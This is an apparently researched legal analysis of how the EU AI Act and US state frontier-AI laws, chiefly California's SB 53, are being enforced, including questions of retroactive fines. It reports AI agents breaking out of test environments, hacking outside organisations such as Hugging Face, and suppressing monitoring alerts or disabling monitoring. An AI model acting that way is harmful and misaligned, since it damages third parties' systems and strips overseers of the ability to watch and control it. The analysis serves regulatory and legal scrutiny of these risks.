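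It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which would normally make an answer voluntary, but Rhein-Zeitung and Mondaq describe them as binding.

These accounts are compatible if the title means only that the Commission did not adopt a formal decision for each letter. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests, so calling one "simple" does not remove the Commission's power to fine a model provider that fails to answer. But a company fined for an incomplete answer could cite the title to argue that it reasonably took the request to be voluntary, as a simple request about an AI system would be. The Commission would then have to show that the company had still acted intentionally or negligently.

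Mätzler may have seen only the letters his firm's clients received. According to Hardwareluxx, the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was still not public in October.

### The questions about the incidents

Press reports differ on when the Commission sent its questions about the July incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent its requests. Virkkunen, however, said in Lisbon that the Office had sent "specific questions" about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November.

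The October reports probably describe the August requests. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of models, which are the subjects of the first safety requests. Punto Informatico wrote that the Office had followed the advice of the Scientific Panel, which met on 9 October, but the Commission had confirmed requests on the same subjects weeks before that meeting. The incidents could have prompted the August questions even if the Office did not ask about them directly.

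6 November is the best date for the questions about the incidents themselves, because the commissioner responsible gave it and distinguished those questions from the earlier requests. If the Office did judge the companies' documents on the incidents insufficient by mid-October, it may have sent a separate letter that month asking for more.

The November questions were more detailed. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO, it also wanted to know which models were involved. A Commission spokesperson said it had also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

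The Scientific Panel had discussed the same problem at its October meeting. The European Commission says it convened this special meeting to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

### Investigation or formal proceedings?

In October, the Commission was gathering facts about OpenAI and Anthropic but had not announced any proceedings against them. Some outlets reported that month that it had opened an investigation of the two companies, which was true only in a loose sense.

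Opening proceedings that could lead to a fine is a separate step. Recital 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation refers to "investigations" before that step, so a company can be under investigation in the ordinary sense even if the Commission has not opened a case against it. The Star likewise called the August requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information, "but it is also possible to start investigations". The companies had to answer the Commission's questions, but the Commission had not formally accused them of anything. Hardwareluxx noted in October that it had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction.

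### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

If the Commission opens a case over the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to models being tested. Constantin reports that lawyers have already said the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

They have a strong textual argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company has no Article 55 duties for a model it has not released.

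The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have given two different explanations. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP, in a report carried by Boursorama, that the Act can apply "from the testing phase" if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market. Under the official's explanation, the Act starts to apply when the model escapes, while Regnier's might also cover how the company set up the test.

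Neither version appears in Article 2, which makes the exemption depend on whether a company has released the model and does not mention the effects of a test. The closest exception to the exemption is for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental break-in does not fit that description well, because OpenAI was not trying out its agent on Hugging Face.

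The Commission could instead argue that breaking into another organisation's systems is not a "testing activity", and so falls outside the exemption from the moment it begins. This is plausible, but the Commission would still have to identify a duty that the company owed for an unreleased model, and the definition of a general-purpose model makes that difficult.

Other parts of the Act help the Commission more:

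- Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
- Recital 114 expects providers to evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".
- Recital 115 says that a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model".
- Providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

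These provisions would make little sense if nothing before release mattered. The two recitals in the preamble carry less weight than Article 55, because recitals help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

The provisions fit together best if the duties apply only to models that are released, but also cover how the company developed them. On this reading, a company that puts a model on the EU market must have evaluated it properly beforehand and dealt with the risks of developing it. What happened in a test would count against the company only if the model was already on the market or the company released it later. The Commission would lose its broadest claim, that an escape is enough by itself, but it could still act over most models that reach European users. It would have no power under these rules over a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal use. The Court of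 Justice has not ruled on any of this.

Much therefore depends on which models were involved and whether they were on the EU market. One of the Anthropic models involved was Mythos 5, which the company had made available to a limited number of partners, according to Știrile ProTV. If any of those partners was in the EU, Anthropic may already have placed the model on the market there. Boursorama reports that the US government had tightly restricted access to Mythos outside the United States, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test the model.

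The official's theory also fits OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's. An OpenAI agent left its test environment. Anthropic says Claude did not escape, because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A rule based on escape could apply to OpenAI and not to Anthropic, even though both companies' models entered others' systems. Regnier's phrase "loss of control" would cover both incidents more easily.

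The effect on the EU market is uncertain too. Hugging Face is an American platform, although developers around the world use it. The official cited the Hugging Face case as an example of an effect on the EU market, but in November the Commission was still asking where the EU had been affected.

The Code of Practice strengthens the Commission's position, but it cannot create duties that the Act does not contain. Its chapter on safety and security covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, and lists loss of control as one of the systemic risks that signatories must manage. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that their tests do not concern the AI Office, because they have promised to manage the risks of those tests.

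Four members of the European Parliament said in September that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing, Boursorama reports. They said this leaves people in Europe "at the mercy of these dangerous experiments". One of them, Brando Benifei, was a main architect of the Act, so his reading carries some weight. But the four were calling for new legislation at the time and so had reason to stress the gap.

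Virkkunen has maintained that the existing law is sufficient. She said in Dublin that modern AI agents did not exist when the Act was launched, but that she was confident the rules could deal with them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), she said the Act applies to all advanced models placed on the European market, whether the provider is based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. That covers foreign companies but leaves open what happens before release. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said at the same event that the EU cannot enforce its law outside its own jurisdiction, according to LBC's *EU ‘satisfied for now’ on AI regulation, says justice commissioner*.

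The AI Office can ask questions without first winning this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and how a company isolates its tests is relevant to whether it manages those models' risks too. A court will probably have to decide the point only if a company refuses to answer, or if the Commission orders a measure or imposes a fine over a model that was still being tested.

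### Calls for stronger enforcement

In July, before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking them to act quickly and use the new tools "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. They did so despite Donald Trump's threats over EU fines on American technology companies, and argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties when appropriate.

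Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The Commission put its safety questions to about ten such companies within a month, but three months after enforcement began it had not moved beyond requesting information.

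In November, a second letter went to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. It came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

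They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, for example about their use of computing power and their evaluation results. This criticism is fair, because the EU has so far only requested information, and the Commission cannot punish a false answer without first discovering that it is false. It could do so by testing the model itself, or by comparing the answer with reports from whistleblowers and outside evaluators. Even an honest answer may be wrong because, as Virkkunen admitted, the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

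The letter also argued that the EU should back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed, and that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The European Council can give the Commission political support, but it does not decide individual cases under the AI Act.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

On 2 December 2026, the AI Act began banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that nobody may place such systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them there. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for a general-purpose model.

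The Commission acted on the first day, but under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires online platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and other risks. It sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps on their services. It asked whether they had assessed the risks, such as fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

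This was probably the quickest way to reduce access to the apps. Their makers may be small, numerous and hard to trace, while a few companies control the stores and search engines where people find the apps. The Commission had also recently used the Digital Services Act on the same problem. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reports. That investigation went further than anything the Commission had announced against a model provider under the AI Act by early December.

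The requests do not show how strictly the authorities will enforce the ban itself. National authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcement, and people can also complain to them or go directly to court. When the ban began to apply, the Commission had published only draft guidelines on it, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before they can read the Commission's final interpretation, although an app sold to undress people in photographs is hardly a borderline case.

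## How are US states enforcing their frontier AI laws?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, while the European Commission was still sending the company questions. He based the case on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He has not announced any case for penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, although a watchdog group has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking it.

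### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), puts stricter duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

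Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

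A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 plainly covers some of what happens inside the company, while lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers a model before its release.

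SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A company with revenue of $200 million that trained a big enough model would have to report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so. Such a company's position resembles a pre-enforcement period with no end date, unless the attorney general can act against it under another law.

### Why breaking a company's own framework is a violation

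SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is one of the grounds for a penalty. The legislature made each company's own written rules binding instead of setting a technical standard for safe models.

If a company's framework promises that outside experts will test any model with advanced hacking skills, releasing such a model without the tests violates SB 53, even if no other law requires them and nobody is harmed. A company whose framework leaves outside testing to its managers' discretion could lawfully skip the same tests. This approach spares the state from writing technical rules for a fast-changing field, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

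A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Until then, outsiders may be judging the company by an outdated version. A change can make a later release lawful, but it does not undo an earlier violation.

SB 53 has no cure period. If the company in the example releases its model on 1 March and completes the promised tests on 10 March, it has still violated the law. A court might set a lower penalty because of the quick repair, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The law makes an exception for misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but not for breaches of the framework itself.

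### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone, and members of the public cannot sue over a violation, as the National Law Review notes. The main exception is that employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

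The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Amendments to the bill reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.0015% for a company with revenue of $65 billion. The EU's ceiling of 3% would be $1.95 billion for the larger company. To match that, California would have to prove 1,950 separate violations and win the full amount for each.

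SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. Releasing one model without a promised safeguard could be a single violation, or a new one for every day the model stays available. The penalty provision mentions severity but not duration, which slightly favours the first reading. No court has ruled on the question, which matters more to the total penalty than the $1 million cap on each violation.

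### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public accusation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, but said in the model's safety report that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

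Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework by releasing a model without the required safeguards. The framework requires models with High cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

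OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

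A court would first have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI's clarification is weak evidence of this, because OpenAI published it with the release that the Midas Project was complaining about. If the court still accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide how autonomous the model was. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not disprove it.

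Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any outcome.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, citing Fortune, reports that the Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, requires the company to assess each new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to give the model a risk level from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no such levels in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

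OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices match regulatory requirements.

These accusations are easier to check than the February one, because anyone can look for the levels in the published reports. OpenAI may have assigned levels without publishing them. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, along with the results. If the levels count as results, leaving them out could itself be a violation. Loss of control is the hardest category for OpenAI to explain, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no separate assessment of it.

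Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the February case especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan, and change it, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

### Incident reports

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state does not have to publish anything about them until 1 January 2027, when the Office must start producing annual summaries with anonymised and combined figures.

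The Office may have received few reports, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury

The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to fit any of these categories. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, and damage above $1 billion seems unlikely. The legislature's amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, so even an alarming near miss can fall outside the reporting duty.

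The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's July test was designed to measure hacking skills, so this exclusion may not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, because exploiting a flaw in the test environment is not enough. A disclosure OpenAI made in early October may come closer to meeting the definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

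### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him as saying his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. SB 53 gives the state no power to test models or inspect developers, so the investigation has relied on Bonta's general power to demand information.

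In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

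Bonta claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, when it had removed safeguards and missed signs that agents were escaping. He also claims that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. He argues that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

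OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point fairly criticises Bonta's choice of defendant, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems, but it is a weak defence against the claims themselves. No court has ruled on either claim.

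The caption of the complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The older laws probably suit this case better. Bonta wants a court to order secure test environments and proper monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty against developers, and only for a few listed failures. Under SB 53, he would also have to match OpenAI's conduct to particular promises in its framework, whereas the unfair competition law covers misleading statements wherever the company made them. SB 53 expressly leaves other remedies in place.

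SB 53 could still matter to the case because California's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and plaintiffs commonly cite a breach of another statute to prove this. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct could violate both SB 53 and the unfair competition law.

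He seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) also reports. The suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations of consumer law by the number of people a company misled. Counted that way, 400,000 misled users would mean $1 billion for one defendant. How a court counts violations could therefore affect the total far more than which law's maximum applies.

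Bonta also had reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. His decision to sue anyway suggests that frontier developers cannot rely on their economic importance to protect them from lawsuits.

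The Hugging Face attack and all the conduct that the Midas Project complained about took place after SB 53 took effect, so OpenAI and the state do not have to argue about whether the law's penalties apply to earlier conduct. They might have had to if the attack had happened in 2025.

### Investigations in other states

On 4 August 2026, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, criticising it for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor* puts the number of states at 15. Such a letter cannot compel an answer as a subpoena can, but it warns the company that more than one state may sue.

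Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Those cases concern a consumer product, so they are weak evidence of how states will enforce laws on catastrophic risk.

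### New York and Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, relies on developers' own published frameworks. But it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers, which must register by filing a disclosure statement. California has no such register, and SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider how outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

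New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, $3 million is only about 0.005% of that revenue, so the penalty is unlikely to deter it by itself. The new office may matter more, because its staff will follow the same few developers each year and can notice when one stops doing what it promised.

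Unlike SB 53, SB 315 in Illinois also requires annual independent audits. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. The Midas Project could only read what OpenAI chose to publish about GPT-6 Astra, whereas an auditor with access to internal records could have settled part of the dispute by checking whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk levels.

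California may change which developers its law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. New definitions could cover developers that achieve dangerous capabilities with less computing power, or exempt some that have fallen behind the frontier. They would take effect only if the legislature acted on the recommendations. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom has also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents and signed two further bills on safeguards.

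### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The federal government could prevent much of this enforcement. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so his administration needs Congress to override the state laws or a court to strike them down. California Attorney General Rob Bonta counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and he opposed all of them.

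SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The state can also let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. If Congress passed a weak standard and barred stricter state ones, SB 53 could lose its force before California had ever used its penalties. Bonta's suit might survive, since unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to businesses of every kind, but that would depend on how broadly Congress worded the ban.

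Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, so he objects specifically to a federal law that removes the states' powers without putting strong duties in their place.

The best-known court challenges by developers to state AI laws concern statutes other than the frontier AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The judge found xAI's arguments too general and hypothetical. The ruling helps California defend SB 53, which also requires developers to publish information, but it is preliminary,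 and a developer with more specific evidence of harm might do better.

In April xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act, which deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. The federal government could support a developer against SB 53 in the same way.

Not all of the largest developers have taken xAI's approach. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Terms.Law (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now spend money to shape state AI laws instead of stopping them. A company that helped write a law may find it harder to challenge it in court, although it can still dispute what the law requires, as OpenAI has done in its disagreement with the Midas Project.

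## Can a developer lawfully be fined for conduct before enforcement began?

The European Commission probably cannot fine a model provider for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, even if the duty already applied. If the breach continued past that date, the Commission can fine the provider for at least the later part. No court has ruled on either point under the AI Act. Both conclusions rest on general principles of European law, which courts have developed mostly in cases about cartels and ordinary crimes.

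### When a regulatory fine counts as criminal

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone for something that was not an offence when they did it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one "applicable" at that time. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission, contains both rules in almost the same words. The EU has not joined the Convention, but Charter rights that match Convention rights have the same meaning, so the case law of the European Court of Human Rights is relevant to Article 49.

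The rule about penalties is the important one for the AI Act's first year. A provider that had no technical documentation in January 2026 was already breaking the law but could not yet be fined for it. A later fine would therefore not punish lawful conduct, but it would apply a penalty that was unavailable at the time. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which the court's registry wrote and which does not bind the judges, states that the ban on retroactive criminal law is unconditional and covers provisions that set penalties as well as those that define offences.

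Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights may protect providers even though a fine under the AI Act involves no prosecutor, prison sentence or criminal record. The Strasbourg court decides for itself what is criminal. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), it set three criteria: how national law classifies the offence, the kind of offence, and the severity of the possible penalty. The kind of offence matters most. Under these criteria, the court has treated breaches of military discipline and a student's misconduct on university premises as non-criminal.

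In *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a large fine on a company as a criminal charge. The Italian competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million in 2003 for fixing prices and dividing up the market for certain diabetes tests, as Bronckers and Vallery recount. Berrisch (2014) explains that the court still allowed an administrative authority to impose the fine, because the Italian courts could review the decision in full. The EU's Court of Justice later used essentially the same reasoning in *Schindler*.

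*Menarini* concerned the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the Convention, but the *Engel* criteria also apply to Article 7. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act closely resemble competition fines. The European Commission must show intent or negligence, the maximum is high, and the fines must be "dissuasive". They are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. A court would therefore very likely treat them as criminal under Article 7.

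It is less certain how strictly a court would apply the protection. Skadden (2015) reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, has held that criminal guarantees need not always apply in full in competition cases. But that case concerned a new method of calculating fines, and the Commission had the power to fine throughout.

### What EU courts have decided about cartels

Cartels often last for years, so the law may change while one is still running.

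From 1988 to 2004, European and Japanese companies ran a cartel in gas-insulated switchgear, which is used in electricity networks. The Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May 2004. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* summary of *Toshiba* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU competition law did not apply to the cartel's effects in the country before that date, even though the proceedings began after it.

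The Court relied on the distinction between procedural and substantive rules. Procedural rules generally apply to every case pending when they take effect. Substantive rules, which determine what is unlawful, normally do not apply to earlier situations unless the law clearly provides for it.

Under the reasoning in *Toshiba*, the Commission cannot fine a provider for conduct before a duty applied. The case is only an analogy for the year from August 2025, because the duties did apply then. Gibson Dunn's *Case C-17/10 Toshiba Corporation et al v. Úřad pro ochranu hospodářské soutěže* (2012) also explains that the early part of the switchgear cartel could be punished under national competition law, which could cover the period up to accession. The AI Act, by contrast, did not replace an older law that imposed fines for the same duties.

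In the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), members of a cartel in district heating pipes complained that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it adopted after they had broken the law. The Court accepted that such guidelines could count as "law" under Article 7, and that a penalty must correspond to the one fixed at the time of the infringement. But it upheld the method because the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. The regulation in force at the time set limits on fines, and the Commission was free to raise the general level within those limits. The Court also expected businesses to take legal advice and assess their risks with special care.

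Some lawyers think this gives regulators too much freedom. Vogel & Vogel (2026), a French law firm, argue that the French competition authority's 2021 notice on sanctions cannot apply to earlier conduct, because harsher quasi-criminal penalties cannot be retroactive even when they come from guidelines. EU courts have not adopted so strict a rule. According to Skadden, the General Court also found the Commission's 2006 guidelines foreseeable, even if they raised the average fine.

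If the Commission published a formula for AI Act fines in 2028, it could probably rely on *Dansk Rørindustri* to apply the formula to a breach in autumn 2026, provided the fine stayed below the ceiling in Article 101. The judgment would give the Commission much less support for a breach in spring 2026, when Article 101 did not yet apply.

A new rule can still affect a situation that already exists. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), a dispute about Czech gas storage, the Court of Justice repeated that a new rule does not apply to situations that became definitive under the old law, but does apply to their future effects. If a provider released a model in March 2026 and still offers it in October, the rules that apply in October govern what it does with the model then.

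### Breaches that began and ended in the first year

The hard case is a provider that released a model in March 2026 without the required risk assessment and completed the assessment in June. The Commission finds out in 2027.

The provider can argue that the wording of the Charter rules out a fine, because it forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence. Article 101 did not yet apply in spring 2026, so no fine was applicable to the missing assessment then, and any fine imposed later would be heavier.

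The distinction in *Toshiba* between procedural and substantive rules also favours the provider. Article 101 contains substantive rules as well as a procedure, because it defines which conduct can lead to a fine, what state of mind the Commission must prove and how large the fine can be. It should therefore not apply to earlier conduct unless the Act clearly provides for this, and the Act contains no such provision.

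The Commission could reply that providers had advance notice of the fines. The EU published the Act in July 2024, including the ceiling on fines and the date Article 101 would begin to apply. A provider in March 2026 could therefore look up the penalty it risked, which is impossible under a truly retroactive law. On this view, the delay in enforcement only gave the Commission time to prepare and was never meant to excuse breaches in the meantime. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes 2 August 2026 as the day the Commission became "formally entitled to exercise its powers", which would fit this argument.

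Some of the Act's wording also helps the Commission. Article 101 covers a provider that "infringed the relevant provisions", without limiting this to infringements after a certain date. Recital 169 (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 169*) provides that fines should be available to enforce the duties of model providers, but it does not address when fines should begin.

The best precedent for the Commission is probably *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta v Commission* (2011). Europe's coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, and the Commission later used a newer regulation to fine a steel company for breaching the treaty while it was in force. The Court of Justice allowed the fine because the Commission had the power to impose it at the time of the decision and applied the substantive rules in force at the time of the conduct. By analogy, the Commission could use a power it gained in 2026 to fine a developer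 for breaching a duty that began in 2025.

The analogy does not extend to the penalty. The expired treaty had provided for fines, and the Court relied on this when it found that the company could have foreseen the consequences of its conduct. During the AI Act's first year, no applicable provision allowed fines on model providers for breaching these duties.

Foreseeability can also help the provider. A careful lawyer in January 2026 would have seen that Article 101 did not apply until August, and could sensibly have advised that a breach repaired before then would not lead to a fine. The Commission's guidelines, which refer to enforcement against providers "not fully compliant on that date", would have supported that advice. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission can limit its own discretion by publishing rules about how it will act. The guidelines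 contain no promise to spare repaired breaches, so this argument would help a provider but would not win the case alone.

The Strasbourg court considered another gap between penalties in *Ruban v. Ukraine* (2016). Ukraine had abolished the death penalty three months before it introduced life imprisonment in its place, and the court refused to give the applicant the benefit of the lighter penalty that had applied in between. The Commission could cite this case to show that a gap in the law does not always help an offender. But the Ukrainian gap was unintentional, which the court took into account, while the EU legislature created its gap on purpose and named the article that would apply later.

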